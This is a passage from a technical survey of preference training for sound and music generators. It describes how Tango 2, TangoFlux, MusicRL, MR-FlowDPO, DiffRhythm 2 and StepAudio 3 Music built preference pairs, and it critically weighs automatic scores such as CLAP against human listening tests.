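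The experiment doesn't show whether the format or the instructions caused the difference, because both varied. Annotators who compared pairs were told to put faithfulness to the prompt first and beauty last, while those who gave ratings judged only visual quality and realism. GRPO subtracts the group's average from every score, so the absolute level of a rating has no effect on the update. Ratings can still help because they record how much better one picture is than another, which a single comparison doesn't.

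### A strong result without a preference stage

A generator can also do well in human comparisons without preference training. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (October 2026) describes a pretrained generator and a GPT-6 agent that turns a short request into a detailed layout, but it describes no preference stage for the generator. In a blind test on 61 design tasks, raters ranked the full system second, behind GPT Image 2 and ahead of Seedream 5.0 Pro. MOSS-Image's generator ranked first when several generators received the same enhanced prompts. The tasks were posters, infographics and app screens, which depend heavily on legible text and orderly layout, so the results may not carry over to portraits or landscapes.

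## Tango 2 and TangoFlux, which apply preference losses to general sounds

AudioCaps, a collection of short recordings with human-written captions, includes the caption "A man is speaking then a sewing machine briefly turns on and off." A sound generator can fail at this prompt by leaving out the sewing machine or by starting it before the man speaks. These mistakes are easy to describe, so a program can make them on purpose to produce a clip that is very likely worse. Qwen and Baidu, by contrast, needed annotators to judge which of two pictures was better.

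Majumder and colleagues trained Tango 2, a generator of everyday sounds such as engines, animals and footsteps, with the same Diffusion-DPO loss used for images. To make the preference pairs, they had GPT-4 write slightly wrong versions of captions. One version was "A sewing machine briefly starts, then a man begins speaking". Another replaced the sewing machine with a blender, and a third replaced the man with a woman. The older, 866-million-parameter Tango model then generated one clip from the original caption and one from the altered caption. The dataset paired both clips with the original caption and labeled the first as preferred and the second as rejected.

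### How Audio-Alpaca was made

The dataset, Audio-Alpaca, contains pairs made in three ways. The simplest was to run Tango several times on the same caption. Majumder and colleagues chose 14,000 varied captions and made four clips for each, either all with 50 denoising steps or with 5, 25, 50 and 100 steps. They scored the clips with CLAP, the network that measures how closely a recording matches a text, and paired the highest-scoring clip, as the preferred output, with each of the other three. After filtering, this method supplied 5,729 pairs.

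Another 4,544 pairs came from captions whose content GPT-4 altered. For a caption about a cheering crowd and race cars, it wrote versions with trains, horses or airplanes. The remaining 4,752 pairs came from captions containing words such as "before", "then" or "followed", where GPT-4 changed the order of events or added or removed an event, as in the sewing machine example.

CLAP also filtered the pairs. A pair made from an altered caption was kept only if the clip from the original caption matched that caption better than the other clip did. Every pair then had to pass thresholds under two versions of CLAP. The preferred clip had to match the caption well, and the gap between the two clips' scores had to be neither too small nor too large. Under one version, the preferred clip had to score at least 0.45, the rejected clip at least 0.40, and the gap had to be between 0.05 and 0.35. This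 left 15,025 pairs.

No person labeled the preference pairs in Audio-Alpaca. People wrote the original captions, GPT-4 generated the faulty ones, and CLAP scores determined which pairs to keep. The preferred clip in each pair is therefore the one that matches the text better according to CLAP, and nobody checked whether listeners would like it more.

Some of the altered captions are correct. One of GPT-4's five versions of the sewing machine caption correctly puts the machine after the man's voice. A clip made from it could be as good as the preferred one, and only the filter could catch the mistake. CLAP is poorly suited to this because, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Resonate*, it tends to treat a caption as a bag of words. It can detect a missing sewing machine more easily than one that comes too early.

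### What Tango 2 improved

The human ratings in the table cover clips for 50 randomly chosen AudioCaps prompts. At least four people rated each clip on a scale from 1 to 5. The other measures are automatic.

| Measure | Better when | Tango | Tango 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound quality, rated by people | higher | 3.81 | 3.99 |
| Relevance to the prompt, rated by people | higher | 3.77 | 4.07 |
| CLAP score | higher | 0.54 | 0.57 |
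| Inception score | higher | 7.87 | 9.09 |
| Mismatch of detected sounds | lower | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Fréchet distance | lower | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| Errors in the order of events | lower | 0.882 | 0.870 |
| Errors in duration | lower | 3.535 | 3.586 |
| Errors in how often a sound occurs | lower | 1.611 | 1.548 |
| Accuracy of start and end times | higher | 0.577 | 0.610 |

The inception score is higher when each clip is clear and the clips vary as a set. The mismatch of detected sounds is a KL divergence between the labels a tagging network gives to the generated clip and those it gives to the real recording.

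The gain in relevance looks reliable. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.85 points, which is typical for such tests, then with 200 ratings per model the gain in relevance would be about 3.5 times its standard error, and the gain in quality about 2 times. Raters liked the clips more even though the Fréchet distance and the duration error both worsened, meaning that the clips as a collection resembled the real recordings less closely.

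The order of events barely improved, even though nearly a third of the pairs came from the captions about sequences of events. The error rate for order fell from 88.2% to 87.0%, and it was 88% when Majumder and colleagues left those pairs out. They credit the pairs with better control over timing. The results support this much better for start and end times, where accuracy was 0.588 without the pairs and 0.610 with them, than for order.

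They also report that Tango 2's advantage grows with the number of events in the prompt. CLAP scores show this pattern, but human relevance ratings rose more for single-event prompts (from 3.49 to 4.10) than for prompts with several events (from 3.80 to 4.07). A sample of 50 prompts can't contain many of both kinds, so the difference may be due to chance.

Without the altered captions, the CLAP score did not improve on Tango's 0.54, though removing them also removed 62% of the pairs. The results don't separate the effect of the DPO loss from that of the supervised fine-tuning before it, so some of the improvement may come from imitating the preferred clips. The whole procedure took about 3.5 hours on two A100 processors.

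### BATON, which asked people

Two months before Tango 2, *BATON* (Liao, Han and colleagues, 2024) improved Tango with human labels. GPT-4 wrote 962 captions, each combining two or three common sound labels, and Tango generated five clips per caption. Annotators marked whether 2,763 of the clips matched their captions, and could skip unclear ones.

People judged some clips only on whether all the sounds were present, and 56% of these matched the prompt while 28% didn't. Of the clips they judged on the order of events, only 38% matched and 59% didn't, which confirmed that order was Tango's greater weakness.

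Liao and colleagues trained a scoring model on these labels, using CLAP's text and audio networks with a few new layers on top. It returns a score r between 0 and 1, and the generator's loss multiplies each clip's denoising error by that score:

L = r(c, x) · e(x) + 0.5 · e(x_old)

The second term is the ordinary error on clips from the original training data, and it keeps the generator from overfitting to the small new dataset. A clip with a score of 0 drops out of the loss, so the generator learns to imitate good clips but not to move away from bad ones. BATON is therefore a form of weighted supervised fine-tuning. Like Diffusion-KTO, it needs no preference pairs, but Diffusion-KTO also learns from disliked clips, which BATON ignores.

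Forty people rated the results on a five-point scale. On prompts with three sounds, which tested order, faithfulness to the prompt rose from 3.83 to 4.41 and sound quality from 4.15 to 4.68. On prompts with two sounds, faithfulness rose from 3.70 to 4.42 and quality from 4.05 to 4.55. The rise in quality is a little surprising, since the annotators had never judged sound quality. Listeners may rate a clip's quality higher when it contains the sounds they expect.

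These gains are larger than Tango 2's, but the raters and prompts were different, so we can't conclude that human labels work better. The BATON paper has a more useful comparison, between training with and without the scoring model's ratings. On the prompts about order, the CLAP score was 35.9% before training, 37.5% after training on all the same clips without the ratings, and 41.9% with them. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing which clips were good. However, the scoring model was built from CLAP, so the CLAP score isn't independent of the training.

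### TangoFlux's loop

Audio-Alpaca and BATON's clips stay the same while the generator changes. TangoFlux replaces its pairs as it learns. Hung and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Tango 2, built it as a flow-matching model with 515 million parameters that makes up to 30 seconds of stereo sound. After ordinary training on about 445,000 recordings, it goes through five rounds of a procedure called CLAP-ranked preference optimization (CRPO):

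```
repeat for 5 rounds:
    choose 20,000 prompts at random from 45,000 AudioCaps captions
    generate 5 clips for each prompt with the current model
    score the clips with CLAP
    preferred output = highest-scoring clip for the prompt
    rejected output  = lowest-scoring clip for the prompt
    use the current model as the new reference model
    train for 8 passes over the 20,000 pairs
```

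Each round of TangoFlux's training requires 100,000 new clips. The model takes 3.7 seconds to generate a clip on an A40 GPU, so generating them one at a time would take about 100 hours. This training is still less online than Flow-GRPO, which generates new outputs for every batch. TangoFlux uses the same pairs for all eight passes of a round, so they become somewhat outdated as the model changes.

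Five clips per prompt seems sensible. After one round, the CLAP score was 0.443 with two clips per prompt, 0.453 with five and 0.455 with ten. The Fréchet distance continued to improve as it fell from 80.0 to 79.1 to 77, so a developer with spare computing power might still choose ten.

The loss adds one term to the flow-matching form of Diffusion-DPO:

L = −log σ(β · m) + e(x_w)

Here m is the margin calculated from velocity errors, and e(x_w) is the ordinary flow-matching error on the preferred clip. Hung and colleagues added e(x_w) to the loss because this error can rise when the loss depends only on the margin.

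The DPO part of the loss gives equal weight to the pull toward the preferred clip and the push away from the rejected one, and the new term adds 1 to the weight of the pull only. With β = 2,000, the value used for Tango 2, the DPO weight starts at 1,000, so an extra 1 makes almost no difference. Once the margin reaches about 0.0038, the DPO weight has fallen to 1, and the pull is twice as strong as the push. As the margin grows further, the update approaches supervised fine-tuning on the preferred clip. Du and colleagues' loss for video, by contrast, makes the pull twice as strong from the start.

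### New pairs against fixed pairs

Hung and colleagues ran the five rounds a second time with the same pairs in every round. The CLAP score peaked in round two and then fell, while the mismatch of detected sounds rose sharply. By round five, both measures were worse than after round one. When each round used new pairs, the CLAP score rose until round four and the mismatch generally fell throughout.

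They attribute the decline to over-optimization. The reference model is supposed to limit how far the generator changes, but here the latest model replaced it at the start of each round. With fixed pairs, each round pushed the generator further in the same direction from a new starting point. Kang and colleagues similarly found that replacing the reference model without limit damaged an image generator.

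The two runs differ in their prompts as well as their clips. Five random draws of 20,000 prompts would cover about 95% of the 45,000 captions, while the fixed run used the same 20,000 throughout. Some of the advantage may come from training on more than twice as many prompts. A run that drew new prompts each round but generated every clip with the original model would have separated the two effects.

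Hung and colleagues also tried GRPO's loss on a fixed set of clips, because running it fully online would have taken too much computation. It did slightly worse than one round of their own method, with a CLAP score of 0.448 against 0.453. Using fixed clips removed GRPO's main advantage, its supply of new outputs, so the result is weak evidence of how GRPO would normally perform.

### Rising errors and better scores

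Hung and colleagues tested the added term by training with and without it on fixed pairs. In both runs, the velocity errors on the preferred and rejected clips rose from round to round, as did the gap between them. The term was meant to keep the error on the preferred clip from rising, but it only slowed the rise, especially after round three, when the errors began to grow much faster under the plain DPO loss.

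Benchmark scores improved while the errors rose. The run with the added term reached higher CLAP scores, but the Fréchet distance and the mismatch of detected sounds were about the same in both runs. The new loss therefore showed a modest benefit, and only on automatic measures.

These improving scores seem to conflict with the decline reported for fixed pairs. This may be because Hung and colleagues measured the improving scores on AudioCaps training prompts. A generator that has overfitted its training pairs can keep improving on familiar prompts while getting worse on new ones.

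Even under plain DPO, where the error on preferred outputs rose faster, the Fréchet distance did not noticeably worsen. This complicates the case for safeguards such as Diffusion-SDPO, which are based on the assumption that a rise in this error is harmful.

### What the human ratings show

The main human evaluation used 50 difficult prompts that GPT-4o wrote and people checked. Each describes three to six events, such as coins spilling onto a table, then a tavern crowd murmuring and a door creaking. At least four annotators rated every clip from 0 to 100 for quality and relevance. Hung and colleagues adjusted the ratings for each annotator's scoring habits and also converted them into Elo scores.

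| System | Quality (Elo) | Relevance (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM 2 | 1,236 | 1,196 |
| Stable Audio Open | 1,444 | 1,268 |
| Tango 2 | 1,419 | 1,507 |
| TangoFlux | 1,501 | 1,628 |

TangoFlux came first on both measures. On the usual Elo scale, its lead over Tango 2 in relevance corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. But this test can't isolate the effect of the preference loss, because the systems also differ in architecture, training data and sound resolution, and the test didn't include TangoFlux without preference training. Even without that training, TangoFlux had a better Fréchet distance than Tango 2 (80.2 against 108.4), partly because it produces high frequencies that Tango 2 lacks.

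A second test, in the final version of the paper, comes closer to an answer. It compares five versions of TangoFlux with the same architecture on 50 AudioCaps test prompts. The human ratings are adjusted for each annotator and then averaged, where 0 is an average rating and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Preference training | CLAP | Fréchet distance | Quality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
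| none | 0.431 | 80.2 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| BATON pairs | 0.437 | 80.5 | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| Audio-Alpaca pairs | 0.448 | 80.0 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| CRPO, one round | 0.453 | 79.1 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| CRPO, five rounds | 0.480 | 75.1 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Here listeners did notice an improvement from preference training, with five rounds raising relevance by 0.39 standard deviations and quality by 0.23. Every set of pairs improved relevance, including Audio-Alpaca, which suggests that training on pairs without human labels can produce improvements that listeners notice. Most of the gain in quality came in the first round, while relevance kept improving in later rounds.

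The size of the gain is less certain. The fully trained version scores 267 Elo points higher in relevance than the untrained one, based on the same ratings, which implies that it would win 82% of comparisons. That looks high for a difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which would give a win rate of about 61% if the two ratings varied independently. Ratings of clips for the same prompt probably vary together, so the true rate may lie in between.

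Hung and colleagues conclude that their way of making pairs beats the two older datasets. It does in this test, but the datasets also differ in size. CRPO's first round has 20,000 pairs, and Audio-Alpaca has 15,025. BATON has only 2,763 labeled clips, which Hung and colleagues turned into pairs by matching good and bad clips for the same prompt. A human-labeled dataset as large as CRPO's might have done much better than BATON.

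Generators also seem to learn better from their own recent clips than from an older model's. Audio-Alpaca and BATON consist of clips from the older Tango, while CRPO uses TangoFlux's own. Training on an older model's clips may be why the BATON pairs made the sound quality worse, just as imitating Pick-a-Pic's pictures made SDXL worse. It is still unknown whether CLAP picks better pairs than people do.

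Neither human test isolates the effect of the loss. Listeners never compared a version trained with the added term to one trained without it. They also never heard a version trained by supervised fine-tuning on the best clip from each set of five, which would have shown whether the rejected clips help.

### How well CLAP stands in for listeners

CLAP ranked the clips used to train TangoFlux, and a closely related version of CLAP scored its outputs in testing. The two versions were trained on the same data and differ mainly in how they process long recordings, so they probably share many errors. The rise in the CLAP score from 0.431 to 0.480 is therefore partly circular, as a PickScore gain would be after training on PickScore. Tango 2 has a similar problem, since CLAP filtered its preference pairs.

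Other evidence suggests that CLAP carries useful information. When Hung and colleagues used CLAP to select the best of ten TangoFlux clips, the mismatch of detected sounds, as measured by a separate tagging network, fell from 1.15 to 1.08. The Fréchet distance hardly changed.

CLAP scores still agree only weakly with human judgments. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared them with listeners' ratings of how well 2,405 clips matched their captions. The rank correlation was only 0.28 overall, and 0.14 for clips from Tango 2. Training on pairs filtered by CLAP could explain part of Tango 2's low figure, since most of its clips may now score well on CLAP whatever their faults. But the correlation for the original Tango was only slightly higher, at 0.18. About four listeners rated each clip, so noise in the ratings also lowers these correlations.

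Kanamori, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) collected the ratings in *RELATE*, for real recordings and for clips from four generators, including Tango and Tango 2. Listeners gave lower ratings when the caption contained words such as "before" or "after", and the drop was larger for generated clips than for real ones. So the generators still handled the order of events poorly, and CLAP is a poor guide to fixing this.

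Takano and colleagues fine-tuned CLAP on only 1,925 human-rated clips, which raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.46 overall and from 0.14 to 0.31 for Tango 2's clips. A scorer like this could replace the original CLAP in TangoFlux's loop without any change to the loss.

Li and colleagues scored clips with Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, instead of CLAP. They prompted it to judge whether a clip contained the sounds in the prompt, and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score. This score had a rank correlation of 0.59 with one set of human ratings, compared with 0.48 for CLAP. They then trained their own 470-million-parameter flow-matching model with Flow-GRPO, using groups of 24 clips.

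| Training | Production quality | CLAP | Match according to Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.923 | 0.458 | 0.651 |
| supervised, on AudioCaps recordings | 5.764 | 0.461 | 0.675 |
| offline DPO | 5.924 | 0.462 | 0.676 |
| GRPO with CLAP | 6.063 | 0.479 | 0.711 |
| GRPO with Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.064 | 0.476 | 0.737 |

GRPO beat offline DPO with either scorer, so most of the advantage came from online training and not from replacing CLAP. The table doesn't include TangoFlux's method, DPO with pairs renewed every round. The table's last column also has a form of TangoFlux's weakness, because its scores come from Qwen3-Omni, the successor of the model that guided the training.

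Li and colleagues also asked ten audio experts to rate clips from 1 to 5, using prompts from *TTA-Bench* (2025), a test of text-to-audio generators. Preference training raised their model's quality rating from 3.44 to 3.86 and its relevance rating from 3.37 to 3.83. TangoFlux scored 3.51 for quality and 3.66 for relevance. The gain from training is better evidence for GRPO than the comparison with TangoFlux, which again involves two different architectures. With only ten clips, the lead over TangoFlux in relevance could easily be due to chance.

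CLAP also doesn't measure whether a clip sounds good. *HarmoniDPO* (2026), which generates sound for silent videos, therefore combines CLAP with one score for how well the sound fits the picture and another for audio quality. Like Hung and colleagues, the paper describes human labels as too expensive to collect at scale. *CoTTAGE* (2026) has since provided them on a scale comparable to Audio-Alpaca, with five ratings of overall quality for each of 10,362 clips.

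## MusicRL, MR-FlowDPO and preferences about music

Listeners can check whether a clip contains the sewing machine mentioned in its caption, but they can't use a caption to decide which of two jazz clips is better music. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned MusicLM, Google DeepMind's music generator, on choices that users had made between its clips. They describe this as the first large-scale attempt to improve an audio generator with human feedback.

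The choices came from AI Test Kitchen, a website where people could try MusicLM. A user typed a prompt, received two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to one of them. The team wanted to capture users' overall taste, so the site didn't tell them what to value, which the team thought would steer them toward particular qualities. The team kept only choices by users who had played both clips, which left 300,000 preference pairs.

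The team preferred users over raters for this purpose. Raters are paid to listen, and they often live in different countries from a product's users, which can affect their taste in music.

### The scoring model and its 60% accuracy

The scoring model takes a caption and a clip's audio tokens and outputs a score. It is trained on the preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and it starts from MusicLM's weights because a version trained from scratch did no better than chance. After slightly more than one pass through 285,000 pairs, it correctly predicted the preferred clip in 60% of the remaining 15,000.

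To see how well people would do, members of the team listened to 156 of the pairs and made their own choices. They also matched the users 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the true rate could be from about 52% to 68%. Cideron and colleagues cite agreement of 73% to 77% for a well-known set of judgments about text summaries.

A better scoring model may have been possible even though the figures are equal. If 72% of listeners prefer the same clip in every pair, two random listeners agree 0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 60% of the time, but a model that always picks the majority's clip matches 72% of individual choices. If listeners instead all prefer the same clip in one pair out of five and split evenly on the rest, two listeners still agree 60% of the time, but no model can match more than 60% of choices. One vote per pair isn't enough to tell which case applies.

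### Reinforcement learning over audio tokens

MusicLM generates two kinds of tokens in alternation. Semantic tokens carry the long-term structure of the music, and acoustic tokens carry its sound. Fine-tuning uses captions only, with no recordings. For each caption the model generates a 30-second clip, the scoring model rates it, and an update changes the probabilities of the tokens in the clip. In simplified form, the objective is

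maximize: (1 − α) · Σ (r − V) · log p(token | earlier tokens, c) − α · Σ KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Both sums run over the tokens of the clip. The clip's score is r, and V is a second network's prediction of that score from the tokens so far. If V is 0.5 and r is 0.8, the update makes the clip's tokens more probable. GRPO replaces V with the average score of a group of outputs, so it doesn't need the second network. α sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original MusicLM, much as β does elsewhere.

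The team also trained with two automatic scores. One came from MuLan, a network similar to CLAP that measures how well music matches a text. The other came from a model that predicted how people would rate a clip's sound quality from 1 to 5. That model was trained on ratings from people who were told to ignore everything else, including whether the music was good.

### What listeners preferred

In the listening test, raters with more than six years' experience of varied musical styles compared clips for 101 prompts, with three raters per comparison. They rated each clip from 1 to 5, considering its match with the prompt, sound quality and overall appeal. Win rates exclude ties, and average ratings cover all of a model's comparisons.

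| Training | Win rate against MusicLM | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 3.07 |
| text match and sound quality | 83% | 3.54 |
| user choices | 74% | 3.54 |
| text match and sound quality, then user choices | 87% | 3.82 |

The model trained on text match and sound quality won 65% of its comparisons with MusicLM, tied 22% and lost 13%. Counting each tie as half a win would lower its win rate from 83%, which excludes ties, to 76%.

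A generator trained with a scoring model that was only 60% accurate won 74% of the time. This can happen because random errors in single judgments partly cancel over thousands of training clips, leaving what users liked on average. Part of what they liked was sound quality, since the predicted quality score rose from 3.5 to about 4 even though training didn't use that score. The text-match score fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55.

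The gap between 83% and 74% is weak evidence that the automatic scores were the better guide, because the raters' instructions mentioned text match and sound quality, which one model had been trained on directly. Also, the people who awarded trophies in AI Test Kitchen did not judge the results.

The model trained on both automatic scores and user choices beat the one trained only on automatic scores in 66% of comparisons, and the one trained only on user choices in 62%. The user choices therefore added something that raters noticed and the two automatic scores had missed. The order of training mattered, and using all three scores at once worked less well. Cideron and colleagues suspect this is because the model began to over-optimize the user score after fewer than 2,000 steps, while the other two scores needed around 10,000.

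### What the ablations say about musicality

Cideron and colleagues then used the scoring model to study what users had listened for. Removing the caption from the model's input hardly changed its accuracy. Users chose the clip with the higher MuLan score in only 51.6% of pairs, and the clip with the higher predicted sound quality in 53.3%. Shortening the audio from 20 seconds to between 3 and 5 seconds lowered the model's accuracy from 60% to 56%. A few seconds should be enough to hear whether a recording is clean, so the drop suggests that users also cared about things that take longer to hear.

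The paper calls the remaining factor musicality, but the experiments never measure it. It is whatever two imperfect scores don't explain. Both clips in a pair also came from the same model and prompt, so they may often have matched the prompt about equally well. In that case, text match couldn't have decided many choices, however much users valued it.

### MR-FlowDPO's three automatic scores

Few developers have a public website where they can collect 300,000 choices from users. *MR-FlowDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead builds preference pairs from three automatic scores. It then uses the flow-matching form of Diffusion-DPO to train two flow-matching music generators on these pairs, one with 400 million parameters and the other, MelodyFlow, with a billion.

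The first score is the text match from a version of CLAP trained on music. The second is production quality on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted by Audiobox-Aesthetics, a network trained on people's ratings of audio. The third, which the paper calls semantic consistency, is new. Ziv and colleagues retrained HuBERT, a network originally made for speech, on music and sorted its internal descriptions of short moments of sound into 1,024 clusters. For each moment in a clip, they calculate the probability that it belongs to each cluster, then average the logarithm of the highest one:

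s = average over moments of log p(most likely cluster)

A moment that fits its best cluster with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69 to the score, and one with probability 0.1 contributes −2.30. The score is based on the idea that coherent music consists of moments the network recognizes clearly. It measures coherence rather indirectly, though, and silence and noise also scored high, so Ziv and colleagues had to set an upper limit.

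To make the pairs, each generator produced 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts. The preferred clip in a pair had to beat the rejected one on all three scores, by a margin in the top 5% of differences on one score and above the median difference on the other two. The final set had 90,000 pairs, less than 4% of the 2.4 million possible, with 30,000 chosen for a top 5% margin on each score.

The method also adds the scores to the prompt, for example "Audio quality is 8.24". During training, these are the preferred clip's real scores. After training, the prompt always includes very high scores.

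Professional annotators compared clips for 100 prompts, with five judgments per pair. For the smaller model, the fine-tuned version's wins over the original exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points overall, 20 for musicality and 12 for sound quality. For MelodyFlow, the margins were 17 points overall and 43 for sound quality, with no clear change in text match. The Fréchet distance to a standard collection of music clips more than doubled for both models, so listeners again preferred output that was less similar to real recordings.

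DPO doesn't account for all of these gains. A version of the smaller model with scores in its prompts from the beginning but no preference training reached 8.25 for production quality, compared with 7.08 for the ordinary version and 8.10 for the full method. The full method had a steadier tempo and a slightly higher enjoyment score. Listeners compared the full method only with the ordinary version, so the prompts may explain much of their preference.

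Training on the preferred clips alone lowered the production quality score to 6.91. This is some evidence that training on rejected clips helps in music too, though only on automatic scores.

### Human labels against automatic ones

Ziv and colleagues also collected 32,000 pairs labeled by people and trained the smaller generator on them. For comparison, they used their automatic rule to make the same number of pairs from the same pool of clips. Enjoyment in the table is another score that Audiobox-Aesthetics predicts.

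| Training pairs | Production quality | Enjoyment | CLAP | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.58 | 6.90 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 32,000 labeled by people | 7.80 | 7.21 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 32,000 made automatically | 7.90 | 7.11 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90,000 made automatically | 8.08 | 7.31 | 0.38 | 1.23 |

The paper concludes that human labels brought no improvement over automatic ones. At equal size, the two sets performed about equally on these measures, and each led on some. The larger automatic set did better on every measure except the Fréchet distance, and its size is a real advantage because automatic pairs are so easy to produce.

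But this comparison relied entirely on scores from neural networks, and nobody listened to the two generators side by side. Production quality and CLAP are two of the three scores used to select the automatic pairs, so the test favoured those pairs. The human labels did slightly better on enjoyment, which was not used in the selection. The test therefore shows that automatic pairs are as good as human ones at raising automatic scores. It doesn't show which generator people would rather hear, which is what human labels are supposed to help determine.

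The automatic rule also kept only pairs with large differences. The description of the test mentions no such filter for the human pairs and gives no details about the annotators or their instructions. Human pairs with clearer differences might have produced better results.

MusicRL provides better evidence on this point because people judged its output. Its model trained with user choices as well as automatic scores won 66% of comparisons. However, 32,000 pairs in a DPO loss might not have had the same effect, because MusicRL had nearly ten times as many human choices and used them through a scoring model.

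### When musical aims conflict

Ziv and colleagues chose three scores because one alone did damage. When they trained on text match only, the CLAP score rose from 0.33 to 0.38 but the tempo became less steady. They measured this by estimating the tempo in successive windows of 3.33 seconds and taking the standard deviation, which rose from 7.8 to 8.4 beats per minute. Adding production quality helped a little, and adding semantic consistency lowered the deviation to 6.0. (Lower isn't always better, since some pieces slow down on purpose.)

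Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, tested such trade-offs more systematically. They applied the original DPO loss to the smallest MusicGen model. They had the model generate six clips for each prompt, then paired each of the two highest-scoring clips with each of the two lowest-scoring. Ranking the clips by CLAP raised the CLAP score but lowered the average Audiobox-Aesthetics score. Ranking by SongEval, a network that predicts musicians' ratings of songs, also lowered the Audiobox score. Ranking by Audiobox lowered the CLAP and SongEval scores.

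All three scores rose when an audio-language model, which takes both audio and text as input, ranked the clips instead. It rated each clip on seven qualities, such as melody, rhythm and match with the prompt, and a weighted average of the ratings determined the ranking. This worked with three different audio-language models, though the gains were smaller than the largest gain from ranking by a single score. Such ratings are poor at judging exact properties. In a separate experiment with a larger generator, rewards based on a key detector's output made the generator follow requests for a particular key. Ratings from an audio-language model had no measurable effect on this, even though the model was instructed to judge whether the clip was in the requested key.

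Songs with words add another conflict, because a singer has to be understood. DiffRhythm 2, a song generator from Xiaomi and Northwestern Polytechnical University, makes songs of up to 210 seconds from lyrics and a description of the style. In *DiffRhythm 2*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DPO separately for musicality, similarity to the requested style, lyric accuracy and sound quality. Improving lyric accuracy often made the music worse. Improving sound quality sometimes helped lyric accuracy but weakened the style, while improving style tended to help musicality. The paper describes these effects but doesn't report scores for the separate runs.

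The usual solution is to train one copy of the generator for each aim and average the copies' weights. Averaging dilutes what each copy has learned, especially as the number of aims grows. Jiang and colleagues instead train one copy on musicality and lyrics together and another on style and sound quality together, then merge the two.

In the first copy's training pairs, the preferred song has to do well on both musicality and lyrics. The rejected song falls short on the music, the words or both, and these three cases are equally common. The paper's wording is loose here, but this reading fits its mention of three cases. If musicality alone decided the labels, the preferred song could be lovely but have slurred words, and the loss would reward the slurring along with the melody. MR-FlowDPO's rule that the preferred clip must lead on all three scores gives similar protection.

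The table compares the two approaches. The first column of figures shows the share of phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, that a recognizer misidentified.

| Preference training | Wrong phonemes | Musicality | Match with text description | Production quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27% | 3.46 | 0.34 | 7.81 |
| four copies, merged | 18% | 3.57 | 0.37 | 7.82 |
| two copies with paired aims, merged | 13% | 3.93 | 0.40 | 7.91 |

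Even the four merged copies improved both the lyrics and the music, so the two aims don't conflict completely, but pairing the aims improved both much more. Jiang and colleagues write that every measure declined without their method, but one Audiobox-Aesthetics score, for how useful a clip would be to someone making content, was slightly higher with four merged copies (7.64 compared with 7.59).

The musicality figures come from SongEval. If SongEval was also used to choose the training pairs, as it was for the previous version of the generator, the gain in musicality is partly circular. Ten listeners with professional musical backgrounds rated the final model 3.77 out of 5 overall, behind the commercial generator Suno V4.5 at 3.92, but they didn't hear a version without preference training.

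Automatic scores can mislead. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *DiffRhythm+* that songs from the previous version received higher Audiobox scores for enjoyment than real songs, 7.35 compared with 7.16. DiffRhythm+ also mostly scored higher on Audiobox than YuE, a larger song generator, but the 30 people in the listening test gave YuE the highest ratings. The team therefore relied mainly on SongEval to choose pairs and used Audiobox only for instrumental music, which SongEval can't rate.

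### StepAudio 3 Music and 2,000 expert pairs

StepFun had used ImageReward to label pictures for NextStep-1, but it used musical experts for its song generator. In *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that predicts 50 audio tokens per second and makes songs of up to five and a half minutes. They made about 2,000 combinations of lyrics and description from about 500 prompts, and the model produced four songs for each combination. Experts ranked the four songs by musicality, coherence of melody and harmony, singing, sound quality and faithfulness to the request, and the best and worst became the preference pair.

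After supervised fine-tuning, Feng and colleagues applied DPO to the model. The table compares the model before DPO, the model after DPO and two commercial generators. The SongBench network rates songs from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including musicality. Text match is the similarity between a song and its description, measured by MuQ-MuLan, an openly available network with the same purpose as MuLan.

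| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO | Suno V5.5 | Mureka V9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SongBench, musicality | 5.64 | 5.75 | 5.59 | 5.94 |
| SongBench, average of seven qualities | 6.54 | 6.64 | 6.56 | 6.89 |
| Audiobox, enjoyment | 7.63 | 7.71 | 7.56 | 7.44 |
| Audiobox, production quality | 8.27 | 8.39 | 8.30 | 8.01 |
| Text match | 0.416 | 0.447 | 0.444 | 0.375 |

All five measures improved together, with no sign of the trade-offs that come from ranking by a single score. This makes sense, because the experts weighed all the qualities at once. The gains also aren't circular in the usual way, since people chose the pairs and networks judged the result. (SongBench did help select songs for the supervised fine-tuning, but that affected both versions.)

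The improvements of about 0.1 on ten-point scales are small, although the gaps between rival commercial systems are often no larger. The evaluation used one song per request, so it doesn't measure how much the scores vary between attempts.

We don't know whether listeners would notice the improvement. In a blind public vote run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, StepAudio 3 Music came fourth with a rating of 1,105. As Feng and colleagues point out, this doesn't directly confirm the effect of DPO, because the prompts, songs and judges differed from those in their before-and-after test. The vote also gives some reason to doubt the measures in the table, since StepAudio 3 Music beats Suno V5.5 on all five but voters ranked Suno V5.5 higher. Each system wrote its own lyrics for the vote, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, a small rise in these scores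 is not strong evidence that a song has become more enjoyable.

### TuneJury, an open scoring model for music

Google used its 300,000 choices to train its own model. In June 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues released a scoring model that anyone can use (*TuneJury*, 2026). They trained it on about 17,500 pairs from four open collections of human judgments. The largest, AIME, contains crowd workers' comparisons of generated music. MusicPrefs also comes from crowd workers, Music Arena consists of votes by website visitors, and SongEval contains ratings by professional musicians, which the team turned into pairs.

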